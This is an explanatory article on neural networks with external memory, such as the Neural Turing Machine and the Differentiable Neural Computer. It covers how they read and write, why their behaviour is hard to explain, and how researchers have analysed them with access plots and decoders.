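# Neural networks with external memory: why they are hard to explain and how they have been analysed

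## How a network with external memory works

An artificial neural network normally holds information in two places. Its weights store what it learned in training, and its activations, the numbers computed as it processes an input, hold intermediate results. A *memory-augmented network* also has a separate memory that it can read from and usually write to. During training, it learns what to store there, where to store it and what to look up later.

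The idea of giving a neural network external memory goes back at least to the early 1990s, when several groups attached a stack to a small network. Modern work starts with the Neural Turing Machine (NTM), which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka of Google DeepMind introduced in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014). They wanted a network to learn short procedures, such as copying or sorting a list, only from examples of inputs and correct outputs. Related mechanisms are now used inside large language models, as lookup tables with millions of entries, and outside them, as databases that language-model agents (programs in which a language model takes actions over many steps) keep between sessions.

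Software can log every read and write to this kind of memory, which may make the network easier to explain. In 2014, Graves and colleagues found that when the controller had no internal state of its own, the pattern of reads and writes was usually easier to interpret than the internal state of a recurrent network. How much this helps depends on what "read" and "write" mean here, since both are less sharply defined than in an ordinary computer.

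### Reading and writing

The NTM has two parts. The *controller* is a neural network of a familiar kind. The memory is a matrix $M$ with $N$ rows, and each row, or *slot*, holds a vector of $W$ numbers. (In the NTM's copying experiment, $N$ was 128 and $W$ was 20.) The NTM's successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), keeps this layout. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, spell out what happens in one time step:

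1. The controller takes in the current input, together with whatever it read from memory on the previous step.
2. It emits a batch of control numbers, which determine what to write, what to erase and which slots to touch.
3. The write changes the memory.
4. The read returns a vector, which feeds into the current output and goes back to the controller on the next step.

An ordinary computer would read one address at step 4. These networks read every slot at once, each to its own degree. The degrees are the *read weights* $w_1, \dots, w_N$, one per slot, which lie between 0 and 1 and in the NTM add up to 1. The result is the *read vector*

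$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i$$

where $M_i$ is the content of slot $i$. This is a *soft read*: a weighted average of the slots. The reason for it is training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, nudges each parameter in whichever direction lowers the error, and for that the output has to change smoothly as the weights change. A jump from slot 4 to slot 5 gives it no slope to follow.

Take a memory with three slots that hold $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and read weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The read returns

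$$0.7\,(1,0) + 0.2\,(0,1) + 0.1\,(1,1) = (0.8,\ 0.3)$$

The controller receives the blend $(0.8, 0.3)$, which later computation uses. No slot contains this vector, although the first slot is the closest to it.

Writing uses a second set of numbers, the *write weights*, and happens in two parts, an erase and then an add:

$$M_i \leftarrow M_i \odot (1 - w_i\, e) + w_i\, a$$

Here $w_i$ is the write weight of slot $i$. The *erase vector* $e$ has $W$ entries between 0 and 1 that set how much to erase at each position in the slot. The *add vector* $a$ is the new content, and $\odot$ means position-by-position multiplication. A slot with write weight 0 doesn't change. A position is fully erased before the new content is added only if the write weight and the erase entry are both 1.

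The network now writes $a = (0,1)$ to the first slot at half strength, with $w_1 = 0.5$ and $e = (1,1)$. The erase step halves the slot's old vector from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5, 0)$, the add step contributes $(0, 0.5)$, and the slot ends up holding $(0.5, 0.5)$. A half-strength write of $(1,0)$ over $(0,1)$ would have produced the same result, so the slot's content no longer shows which vector came first. Repeating the earlier read with the same read weights now returns $(0.45, 0.65)$.

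(The example leaves half of the write weight unused. The DNC permits that, because its write weights may add up to less than 1. In an NTM the other half would have to land on some other slot.)

A trained network can put nearly all of its weight on a single slot, in which case reads and writes behave much as they do in a computer. The equations allow this but don't require it.

### Choosing the slots

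Both sets of weights have to come from somewhere. In *content-based addressing*, the controller emits a vector $k$, the *key*, and the network compares it with every slot:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathrm{sim}(k, M_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathrm{sim}(k, M_j)\big)}$$

The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity. In the NTM and the DNC it is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The *key strength* $\beta$ is a positive number, also from the controller. Dividing by the sum over all slots makes the weights add up to 1. (This exponentiate-and-divide operation is the *softmax*, and it turns up in nearly every design below.)

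In the three-slot memory, the key $(1,0)$ has similarities of 1, 0 and about 0.71 to the slots. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.47, 0.17 and 0.35, so the read mixes the contents of all three slots. With the same key and memory but $\beta = 10$, the weights are 0.95, 0.00 and 0.05, which is close to reading the first slot alone.

A network can retrieve a whole fact from a fragment of it, because a key that matches only part of a slot's content can still give that slot most of the weight, and the read then returns the rest of the content too.

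Content-based addressing suits some tasks poorly. A procedure that multiplies $x$ by $y$ should work whatever their values, so it needs to find them by location. For this the NTM adds *location-based addressing*, which modifies the content weights in three steps. First, a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 blends them with the weights from the previous step. At $g = 0$ the key has no effect and only the previous weights are used. Next, a shift moves the weights along the rows. The shift is also soft, so if the controller assigns 0.1 to "one back", 0.8 to "stay" and 0.1 to "one forward", a weight on a single slot spreads over three. To counter the spreading, the last step raises every weight to a power $\gamma \geq 1$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With $\gamma = 2$, the weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 become roughly 0.015, 0.97, 0.015.

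With these controls, an NTM can look something up by content, step through consecutive slots, or find a slot by content and then move to its neighbour. In principle, content-based addressing alone could do all of this, since a slot's content can include its own address. But Graves and colleagues found that building in location-based addressing was essential for some kinds of generalisation.

### The main designs

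The DNC fixes three weaknesses that its 2016 paper lists in the NTM. The NTM cannot prevent blocks of stored data from overlapping, and it cannot free a slot for reuse. It also preserves the order of a sequence only while it writes to neighbouring slots, so if it jumps elsewhere, it loses the link between what it wrote before and after the jump.

The DNC keeps a *usage* number between 0 and 1 for each slot. Writing to a slot raises its usage, and after a read the controller can lower it through a "free gate", which marks the slot as available. To find space, the network ranks the slots from least to most used and gives each a write weight of one minus its own usage, multiplied by the usages of all the slots ranked before it. If three slots have usages of 1, 0.2 and 0.5, the second gets $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, the third gets $(1 - 0.5) \times 0.2 = 0.1$, and the first gets nothing. The controller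 can then blend this allocation with a content-based choice, or close a write gate and write nothing.

To track the order of writes, the DNC maintains an $N \times N$ *link matrix* $L$, whose entry $L[i,j]$ is close to 1 if slot $i$ was the next one written after slot $j$. Multiplying the read weights by $L$ moves them to whatever the network wrote next, wherever that is in memory, and multiplying by the transpose moves them backwards. Each read mixes three modes (backward, by content, forward) in proportions that the controller sets.

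Soft access takes a lot of computation and memory because every read and write touches every slot. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) keep only the largest few read weights, typically four or eight, and set the rest to zero. Their network writes to the slots it has just read or to the slot that has gone longest without access. With 64,000 slots and a sequence of 100 steps, training an NTM took 29 GiB of computer memory, while training their version took 7.8 MiB. A sparse read is still an average, but of only a few slots, so the result could have come from far fewer places.

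**Stack networks** restrict access instead. In *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, Joulin and Mikolov (2015) let the controller push a value onto the stack, pop the top value off, or do nothing. These actions are soft too. The controller assigns a probability to each one, and every level of the stack becomes an average, weighted by these probabilities, of the value above it, the value below it and its own value. Suppose a stack holds 0.8 on top of 0.2, with empty positions set to −1, and the controller pushes the value 0.5 with probability 0.9 and pops with probability 0.1. An exact push would give 0.5, 0.8, 0.2, but the soft push gives 0.47, 0.62, 0.08. These small errors accumulate over long sequences, so Joulin and Mikolov try rounding the actions to all-or-nothing after training. The controller sees only the top of the stack (the top two values in most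 of their experiments), so it chooses which action to take but not where to read.

**Memory Networks** fill their memory before reading from it. In the version described in *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015), the network automatically stores every sentence of a short story, one per slot. It gives each sentence $i$ two vectors: $m_i$, which it compares with the question, and $c_i$, which it uses to form the output. The network also converts the question into a vector $u$. It then computes weights $p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(u^\top m_i)$, reads $o = \sum_i p_i c_i$, replaces $u$ with $u + o$, and queries the memory again. Each pass is called a *hop*. After a fixed number of hops, usually three, a final layer turns the result into an answer.

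*Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) gives an example with five stored sentences and the question of what colour Greg is. Most of the weight falls on the sentence stating that Greg is a frog on the first hop, the one stating that Brian is a frog on the second, and the one stating that Brian is yellow on the third. The network answers "yellow". No single lookup could have linked Greg to the colour. Error rates measured by Sukhbaatar and colleagues support this, since on questions that need two supporting facts the error was 62.0% with one hop and 15.6% with two.

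**Lookup memories inside language models** are not written to after training. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), a 12-layer language model with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer model without it. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), by Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta, enlarged this design. This work replaces some layers of a language model with a table of keys and values. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model finds the few keys that best match a query and averages their values. Comparing the query with millions of keys would be too slow, so the design splits every key into two halves and stores two short lists of half-keys. The model can find the best combinations by searching only these lists. In the version built on an 8-billion-parameter model, two lists of 4,096 half-keys represent about 16.8 million full keys.

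*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, in which a fixed formula (a hash), rather than the network, determines which memory slots are read. The hash turns the last few tokens of the text into row numbers in a large table, and the model fetches those rows. The network's state affects only the next step, where a gate between 0 and 1 scales the fetched vector down if it fits the context badly. Anyone with the text and the formula can compute every lookup before the model runs, so a list of lookups doesn't show how the model used the fetched rows, but the gate values might.

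Whether these tables count as external memory is arguable, because their entries are trained weights. *Memory for Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), classes Engram as explicit memory that changes only offline. It puts kNN-LM in the same class, but kNN-LM is a clearer example of external memory because its datastore is separate from the model's parameters. Each entry in the datastore pairs a vector that a language model computed for a passage with the token that followed that passage in the text.

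The memory store of a language-model agent is the least like the NTM. It typically holds text, such as conversation records, facts about a user, results from tools, and notes on what worked last time. The agent typically adds entries as it works. When a new task arrives, a search by keyword or vector similarity selects some entries, and ordinary software pastes them into the language model's input. An entry either reaches the input or doesn't, and a person can read both the store and the selection. Soft weighting still happens inside the language model, which weighs the pasted text against everything else in its input.

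### Hidden state, context and external memory

A recurrent network also has a memory. It processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-length vector, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. The main difference from external memory is that the size of this memory is tied to the number of parameters. Rae and colleagues point out that in an LSTM, the standard recurrent design of the 2010s, the number of parameters grows with the square of the memory's size, whereas an NTM can have more slots without more parameters. The DNC's designers call its memory "external" because the network behaves the same whatever the memory's size, as long as the memory doesn't fill up, and they could enlarge the memory of a trained network without retraining it.

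In 2014, Graves and colleagues compared the controller to a computer's processor, the memory matrix to its RAM, and the hidden state of a recurrent controller to the processor's registers. The comparison is useful partly because it shows that most of these networks can hold information in both the hidden state and the memory matrix. An item can pass from input to output through the hidden state without being stored in the memory matrix, a route known as a *bypass*.

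External memory is harder to distinguish from a transformer's context. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, caches vectors for each token it has processed. Its attention mechanism reads them by softmax over similarities followed by a weighted average, which is a content-based soft read. Zhoubian and colleagues still class the cache as implicit memory because the architecture fixes how the model fills and reads it, with no independent operation for addressing or changing an entry. This criterion is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the older designs well. The Memory Network of 2015 also stores everything in order and reads by attention, so by that test it looks more like a transformer's context than like an NTM. The survey also has a boundary class for models that save cached vectors from earlier text and search them later. The border is therefore partly conventional.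 In the clear cases of external memory, the network or the program around it controls what gets written and overwritten.

### Three senses of "explaining"

Someone who asks for an explanation of such a network may want any of three different things.

Graves and colleagues trained a neural Turing machine (NTM) to copy sequences, then examined its reads and writes and summarised the algorithm it follows in a few lines of pseudocode. The network writes each input to the next memory slot, returns to the starting slot when the input ends, and reads the slots in the same order.

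One can also ask which stored items produced a particular output. Graves and colleagues gave a DNC a map of part of the London Underground, with one connection per slot, and asked it to follow a route. At one step, the key the network emitted decoded to a station and a line, without a destination. The slot it retrieved held the complete connection, including the destination, which was the answer.

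The third is prediction: saying in advance what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried, including where it will fail.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others, as the copying NTM shows. It had trained on sequences of up to 20 vectors. Its memory had 128 slots and its shifts wrap around from the last slot to the first, so anyone who knows the mechanism can predict that a sequence longer than 128 vectors will start to overwrite its own beginning, and it did. A sequence of 120 vectors fits in memory, so following the pseudocode would produce a perfect copy. The network instead repeated one vector partway through and pushed everything after it one step back.

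## Why these networks are hard to explain

The copying NTM is one of the simplest of these networks, yet nothing in its pseudocode indicates that it will repeat a vector when the input is 120 vectors long. Six features of networks with external memory make such gaps between pseudocode and behaviour common. A designer can remove some of these features, but the network usually loses some ability as a result.

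### Several inputs end up in one vector

Partial writes pile up. Suppose that a network writes to one slot three times, each time at half strength and with every entry of the erase vector at 1. The slot ends up with 0.5 of the latest vector, 0.25 of the one before, 0.125 of the first, and 0.125 of whatever it held at the start. A soft read then averages slots that each have a history like this. If one works backwards through the write equation, the read vector turns out to be a weighted sum of everything the network has ever written:

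$$r = \sum_{t} c_t\, a_t, \qquad c_t = \sum_{i} w^{\mathrm{read}}_i\, w^{\mathrm{write}}_{t,i} \prod_{s>t}\big(1 - w^{\mathrm{write}}_{s,i}\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the vector that the network added at step $t$, $w^{\mathrm{write}}_{t,i}$ is the write weight of slot $i$ at that step, and the product is the fraction that survives later writes. (The formula assumes full erasure and leaves out the remains of the starting memory.)

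A log of all the weights is enough to compute every $c_t$ exactly, but the coefficients identify a single write only if one of them is much larger than the rest. In *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021) give this as a reason for modifying the DNC, since it is hard to tell which step prompted a read once several steps share a slot.

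The read weights can also be blurrier than the task requires. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness*, traced some of this blur in the DNC to the similarity function, which compares the key with the whole slot, including the data to be retrieved. For example, let each slot hold a two-number tag followed by two numbers of data. To find the tag $(1,0)$, the network emits the key $(1,0,0,0)$, with zeros in place of the unknown data. Slot A holds $(1,0,2,2)$, which has the right tag, but its cosine similarity to the key is only 0.33. Slot B holds $(1,1,0,0)$, which has the wrong tag, but it scores 0.71 because its data are zeros and don't lengthen its vector.

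The DNC's link matrix, which records the order of writes, also blurs. Every write updates the links, so a write spread over several slots adds noise. The blur then compounds because the network multiplies by the matrix at each step along the chain of writes. If each step keeps 0.9 of the weight on the right slot and scatters the rest, only about 0.35 has stayed on the right path after ten steps.

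### What the network reads changes what it writes

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, express the feedback from reads to an LSTM controller, with input $x_t$ and previous read $r_{t-1}$, as

$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}\big([x_t,\ r_{t-1}],\ h_{t-1}\big)$$

The new state $h_t$ shapes the next write, so each write depends partly on the last read. That read was a blend of earlier writes, which depended partly on earlier reads.

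The number of possible causal routes from an input to an output grows exponentially with the number of steps between them. Suppose information from step 1 affects the output at step 10. It can stay in a memory slot for any number of steps before the network reads it, changes it in the controller and writes it back. This could have happened at any subset of the eight steps in between, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible routes. Over 100 steps there are $2^{98}$, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$. The hidden state adds more routes because it also carries information forward.

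The coefficients $c_t$ show which writes contributed to a read, but not which inputs contributed to those writes.

La Rosa and colleagues removed the feedback from reads to the controller in their simplified DNC because that feedback made it harder to map slots to input steps. But their controller is still an LSTM, so the state it writes at step 7 can contain traces of steps 1 to 6. Matching that slot to the seventh input is therefore a reasonable guess, but it may be wrong.

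### Slot numbers mean little

With content-based addressing, the order of the memory slots does not affect what the network reads. *Order Matters* (2015) describes this as a useful property for processing sets.

Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, so that $PM$ is the memory $M$ with its rows in a different order. The weight of a slot depends on the similarity between the key and that slot's content, divided by a sum over all the slots, and neither depends on where the slot is. Reordering the rows therefore reorders the weights in the same way: $w' = Pw$. The new read is

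$$r' = (PM)^\top (Pw) = M^\top P^\top P\, w = M^\top w = r$$

because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix.

In the three-slot memory used earlier, with contents $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the key $(1,0)$ at strength 1 gives weights of 0.47, 0.17 and 0.35 and the read $(0.83, 0.53)$. Storing the same vectors in the order $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ changes the weights to 0.35, 0.47 and 0.17 but leaves the read unchanged.

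The result extends to whole runs. The write equation treats each row separately, so if the write weights are also content-based, the memory after the write is the reordered version of what it would have been. The next read is then the same, and so on to the end. The DNC's usage numbers and link matrix reorder along with the slots, so the result holds for the DNC as well, apart from ties. (When two slots are equally free, some convention in the software decides which one comes first.)

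Two runs with identical outputs can therefore produce very different plots. The reads might form a clean diagonal across the memory in one plot and a scatter of dots in the other, though neither plot is more correct.

Location-based addressing removes most of this freedom. A shift moves weight from slot $i$ to slot $i+1$, so a reordering leaves behaviour unchanged only if it keeps neighbouring slots adjacent and in the same order. The new position of slot 0 then determines all the others, which leaves only the $N$ rotations of the memory. For the 128 slots of the copying NTM, there are 128 arrangements instead of about $4 \times 10^{215}$. The starting point remains arbitrary. Wang and colleagues inferred that one of their networks, which had 20 slots, began writing at slot 17, although nothing about its task (reversing a sequence) favours that slot. A stack doesn't have this problem, because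 its structure determines which position is the top.

### The network invents its own code

Knowing which memory slot matters is useful only if one can interpret its contents. Training rewards correct outputs, so the stored vectors can take any form the controller can use, including forms that people can't interpret.

Graves and colleagues encountered this difficulty in 2014 with a task called associative recall. The NTM received a list of items, each made of three six-number vectors, with a marker between items. It then received one of the items again and had to output the next one in the list. The plots puzzled them at first because the network seemed to jump straight to the right place without searching for the query item. They then noticed that it also wrote a vector to memory at each marker, and that these vectors differed from item to item. They concluded that it was compressing the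 three vectors of the preceding item into one. When the query came, the network computed the same compressed vector again, found the matching slot, and moved one slot forward. Because the compressed vectors appear nowhere in the input, someone who looked only for copies of the input would have missed this essential step.

Csordás and Schmidhuber suspected that a standard DNC could handle a short copying task only by using a different key each time it repeated a sequence, a method that wouldn't extend to longer versions. They write that this hypothesis is hard to prove because neither the written vectors nor the keys are "easily human-interpretable".

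The code is arbitrary for much the same reason as the slot numbers. Reordering the $W$ positions in the same way inside every slot of a trained NTM, and rewiring the controller's weights to match, doesn't change the network's behaviour. With 20 positions there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ equivalent networks, and training could have ended at any of them. So even if someone works out that position 3 means "start of sequence" in one network, it may mean something else, or nothing, in another.

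Agents that store text mostly avoid this problem, at least in the store itself.

### Old writes can cause new failures

At any step, the output depends on the current input, the controller's state, the last read and the entire memory. The copying NTM's memory holds 2,560 numbers. Even if each number could only be 0 or 1, the memory would have $2^{2560}$ (roughly $10^{770}$) possible contents, and testing an input on an empty memory checks only one of them.

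The DNC has a fault of this kind. When its controller frees a slot, the usage number falls but the old vector stays where it is, and content-based addressing can still find it. Csordás and Schmidhuber tested this on a task in which the network copies one sequence after another until it has to reuse its 16 slots. To start each copy, the network needs to find the beginning of the current sequence, which it can do by storing a tag there. By the second sequence there may be two such tags, one current and one left over from a sequence that the network has already finished with. Both match the key equally well. The standard DNC could not solve the version of this task with many repeats. A version that wipes freed slots and sharpens the links solved it perfectly. (That the leftover tags were the reason is their hypothesis, but it fits.)

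A wrong output can be caused by a write from an earlier sequence. Someone who looked only at the step where the output went wrong would see an ordinary search with a sensible key. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemTrace* that in language-model agents, the gap between cause and failure can span whole sessions.

### Findings about one design seldom carry over

Neural networks with external memory come in many designs. Le (2019), in *Memory and attention in deep learning*, sorts external memories for recurrent networks into four broad kinds, one of which is matrix memory, and says that the field lacks theoretical foundations. Wang and colleagues name the diversity of designs as one of the two main obstacles to interpreting these networks. If two networks differ in controller, memory and interface, nobody can tell which of these makes them behave differently.

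One study kept the controller and the interface fixed and changed only the memory, comparing an NTM-style matrix with a stack. Both versions learned to reverse sequences of up to five items and could then reverse longer ones. On arithmetic expressions, only the stack version still worked on inputs longer than those it had trained on. The two versions also used different strategies, so explaining how the matrix version reverses a sequence doesn't explain how the stack version does it.

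Even a small design change can alter how a network solves a task. Csordás and Schmidhuber gave identical inputs to two DNCs with the same design, except that one had an extra step to sharpen the links between successive writes. The DNC with this step followed the links through every block, while the other barely used them and found its place by content. A DNC can therefore copy a sequence in at least two ways, and which one it uses depends on a detail that a summary of the design might leave out.

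### The argument from computability

All of this makes explanation laborious. An argument from computability theory concludes that, in general, it is impossible.

The argument starts from the claim that a controller with unlimited memory can do anything a computer can. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a small set of rules plus an endless tape. The controller can act as the rules and the memory slots as the tape. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018) describes both the NTM and the DNC as Turing-complete in this sense, given enough steps and memory.

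No procedure can decide, for every such network, whether it outputs *yes* on at least one input. For any computer program, one can build a network that ignores its input, simulates the program, and outputs *yes* if the program finishes. Deciding whether this network ever outputs *yes* would also decide whether the program finishes. That is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve for all programs. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls it the most fundamental of the unsolvable problems that come with a Turing-complete network. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

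Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a version of Rice's theorem directly for recurrent networks. It covers properties of the function the network computes, such as whether small changes to the input can cause large changes in the output, but not properties of how the network computes it, such as running time. Their idealised network has an endless row of registers, which makes it closer to a network with external memory than to an ordinary recurrent one. It also has counting and jump instructions borrowed from a model of a conventional computer. In the proof, the network's computing power comes from these instructions rather than from matrix multiplications, so the theorem has less to do with neural networks than the paper's title suggests.

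*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) formally defines reverse engineering, then uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can reverse engineer arbitrary systems with infinitely many states.

Real networks have finitely many states, so Rice's theorem strictly doesn't apply to them, and an exhaustive search could in principle settle what a network can and can't output. But there are too many states to search in practice. If each of the copying NTM's 2,560 memory values takes 32 bits, the memory has 81,920 bits and $2^{81920}$ possible contents, about 1 followed by 24,660 zeros. For the same reason, programmers can't check their software by listing all the states of a laptop.

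Finite precision is a more serious objection, though mainly for recurrent networks *without* external memory. The classic proof that these are Turing-complete, by Siegelmann and Sontag in the early 1990s, packs the whole tape into one number. It writes the tape as a base-4 fraction, using the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1, so the tape 0, 1, 1 becomes $1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 \approx 0.484$. Tapes that start with 0 give at most 0.5 and tapes that start with 1 give at least 0.75, and this gap lets the network read the first symbol reliably. But a standard 32-bit number has room for only about 12 such symbols. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) makes this objection and adds that gradient-based training seems unlikely to find such constructions.

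External memory avoids the precision limit because the tape can be stored one symbol per slot, in as many slots as it needs. *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism* (Mali, Kifer and Ororbia, 2023) describes a network with bounded weights and finite-precision connections that can simulate any Turing machine in real time. A device with finitely many states in total can't do this, so the network must have unlimited storage somewhere. Rounding alone therefore doesn't make a general checker possible.

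Limiting the running time helps more. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a small network, four units wide, that is repeatedly applied to its own output. They ask whether any starting point in a given region can lead to a given target region.

- With no limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable.
- With a limit $T$ that counts towards the size of the problem in full (a limit of 1,000 counts as 1,000 symbols), it is NP-complete. A "yes" is then quick to check once someone supplies the right starting point, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.
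- With $T$ written as an ordinary binary number, so that ten digits are enough for a limit of about 1,000, the question is NEXP-complete. Problems in this class provably have no efficient general method.

So a time limit makes an otherwise unanswerable question answerable, but answering it can still take a great deal of computation. Narrowing the network doesn't help, because four units are enough for all three results. The difficulty isn't specific to memory either, since Bournez and colleagues show that the question is NP-complete even for a single pass through an ordinary feedforward network of the same width. Memory adds steps over which an early state can matter, and an agent whose store grows for months has far more of these steps than an NTM that resets its memory before each sequence.

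The computability argument supports only a fairly modest conclusion, which is that nobody can build a tool that takes any network with unlimited memory and any question about its behaviour and always returns the right answer. Such a tool could exist for networks with bounded memory and bounded running time, but it could need an enormous amount of computation in the worst case. These results also concern the worst network that someone could construct, and training may rarely produce anything like it. Dantsin and Wolpert say that their theorem leaves room for tests on restricted classes of networks, just as undecidability hasn't prevented people from verifying particular pieces of software. Kant makes the more practical complaint that people can rarely extract an explicit program from a trained network, so they can't guarantee what it will do on larger inputs. Blended vectors, feedback and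 an unknown code are enough to explain that difficulty without the theorem.

### The case for "interpretable by design"

However, La Rosa and colleagues, who build explanation tools for networks with external memory, note that these networks are "usually claimed as more interpretable by design".

There are good reasons to think that an external memory makes a network easier to explain. An LSTM stores all its information in one vector and rewrites that vector at every step. A network with external memory stores information in separate slots and uses it in separate events, which can be logged exactly. A read weight of 0.9 is the number the network multiplied the slot by, not a later estimate of how much the slot contributed. The addressing rule is a known formula, so anyone can work out why one slot scored higher than another. The coefficients $c_t$ also break any read down exactly into past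 writes, which has no obvious counterpart for an LSTM's hidden state.

Trained networks also tend to behave more neatly than the equations require. In the copying experiment, nearly all the weight at each step fell on one slot, and the vectors read from memory matched those written to it. Logs can also help explain mistakes. Graves and colleagues trained another NTM to predict the next bit of a binary sequence in which the chance of a 1 depended on the previous five bits. The network appeared to keep a running tally for each five-bit pattern in its own slot. The log shows that it accessed the slot for 01111 when the last five bits were 01101, which may explain a clear error it made at that point.

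Designers can also make these networks easier to interpret. The simplified DNC of La Rosa and colleagues avoids overwriting by choosing slots only by how little the network has used them. As long as there is enough room, each slot tends to hold the result of one step. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller emit a mask that blanks out part of the key and of every slot before the comparison. They did this for accuracy. In the tag example, the mask $(1,1,0,0)$ gives slot A a score of 1 and leaves slot B at 0.71. The mask also shows which part of the slots the network is searching. When they trained a network to retrieve stored pairs from either half, the mask changed as the queries switched from one half to the other.

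However, the fact that software can record memory accesses doesn't settle much by itself. Software can record every activation of an LSTM as well, and nobody calls LSTMs interpretable on that account. The advantage of external memory is real only if single entries in the record mean something, and for that several things have to be true of the network in question:

- The answer has to depend on the memory. If the controller takes a bypass, the record may look perfectly orderly and have nothing to do with the output.
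- Reads and writes have to be sharp, and each slot has to hold one item at a time. Otherwise "it read slot 7" doesn't pick anything out.
- What the network writes at a given step has to come mainly from the input at that step, not from a running summary of everything before it.
- Someone has to be able to decode the stored vectors, or at least know where each one came from.
- For prediction, the pattern in the record has to persist on inputs that nobody has logged. The copying NTM meets the other conditions rather well and fails this one at length 120.

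An external memory doesn't guarantee any of these, although particular designs guarantee some. In a Memory Network the origin of every slot is known, but a read can still spread over many sentences. The simplified DNC comes close to one step per slot, but only by giving up the ability to update an item in place. An agent with a store of text does best on this list because people can read its entries, but how the language model then uses an entry is as hard to explain as how it uses the rest of its input.

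## Plotting reads, writes and stored contents

The simplest way to use a log of reads and writes is to plot it. Graves and colleagues did this in 2014 for all five of the NTM's tasks, and most of their conclusions about how the network worked started from these plots.

### How to read an access plot

An *access plot* is a grid with one column per time step and one row per slot. The shade of each cell gives the read or write weight. In the NTM plots, black stands for 0 and white for 1. For a network that copies three vectors, the numbers behind the plot might look like this (blank cells are close to 0, and the end marker arrives at step 4):

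| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 5 | write 0.98 | | | | read 0.97 | | |
| Slot 6 | | write 0.98 | | | | read 0.96 | |
| Slot 7 | | | write 0.97 | | | | read 0.95 |

A single bright cell in a column means the network used one slot at that step, while several grey cells mean it blended several slots. The plot shows a diagonal line when the network steps through neighbouring slots, a horizontal line when it stays on one slot, and a break when it jumps.

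For the copy task, Graves and colleagues drew three panels for the input phase (the inputs, the vectors added to memory and the write weights) and three for the output phase (the outputs, the vectors read and the read weights). Both weight panels show a thin diagonal line over the same slots, and they derived their pseudocode for copying from these panels. A network that blended its slots or stored the sequence in reverse would have produced different panels.

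Smaller marks are harder to interpret. In a run where the network had to output a sequence six times, the read panel has a white dot near the bottom. Graves and colleagues suggest that the dot marks an intermediate slot that sends the network back to the start of the sequence, like a "goto" statement in a program. That may be right, but a single dot is weak evidence for it.

They had more to go on in the next-bit task, with its apparent tally for each five-bit pattern. The write weights fade as the same pattern recurs, and they suggest that the memory may hold the proportion of ones instead of a count. The arithmetic fits. To update an average after $n$ observations with a new bit $b$, one computes

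$$p \leftarrow p\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n+1}\right) + \tfrac{1}{n+1}\, b$$

which is the NTM's write equation with full erasure and a write weight of $1/(n+1)$. If the network worked exactly this way, its write weights would fall as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which someone could check against the log.

Plots are most convincing when the question is narrow. In the DNC paper, Graves and colleagues tested whether the network would free and reuse slots by giving it ten slots and a series of sequences with 50 vectors in all. The plot shows the network writing to the same slots repeatedly, freeing them while it reads and claiming free ones while it writes. The controller had no hidden state in which to keep the vectors, so the network could hardly have handled them all without reusing slots. The plot confirms that it used the built-in mechanism to do so.

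### Decoding what the slots hold

An access plot shows where the network read and wrote, but not what was there. For the London Underground task, Graves and colleagues tried to show both. They labelled the rows of their plot with entries such as "Oxford Circus>Tottenham Court Rd" and used two colours for the DNC's two read heads, which each do their own read at every step. A strip below shows each head's access mode. One head follows the links between writes to step through the route instructions, while the other looks up stations by content.

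Graves and colleagues sorted the rows of this plot by the order in which the network wrote to them, so the diagonal of writes comes partly from the sorting. Sorting is sensible because the DNC's slot numbers are arbitrary, and the reads are still informative because they show which earlier writes the network went back to. The caption suggests that a decoder produced the labels, but the methods section describes them as the network's inputs, each placed beside the slot with the strongest write at that step. If the methods section is right, a label shows what the network was receiving when it wrote to the slot, which may differ from what the slot holds.

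They trained a decoder for the vectors themselves, using *logistic regression*, a simple model that chooses between labels by taking weighted sums of its inputs. It learned from 40,000 examples, each pairing a vector that the DNC wrote with the connection the DNC was receiving at the time. Stations and lines had three-digit codes, so the decoder consisted of nine classifiers, one for each digit of a connection. They applied it to the key and to the slot with the highest read weight, which is how they found that the key lacked a destination and the slot supplied one.

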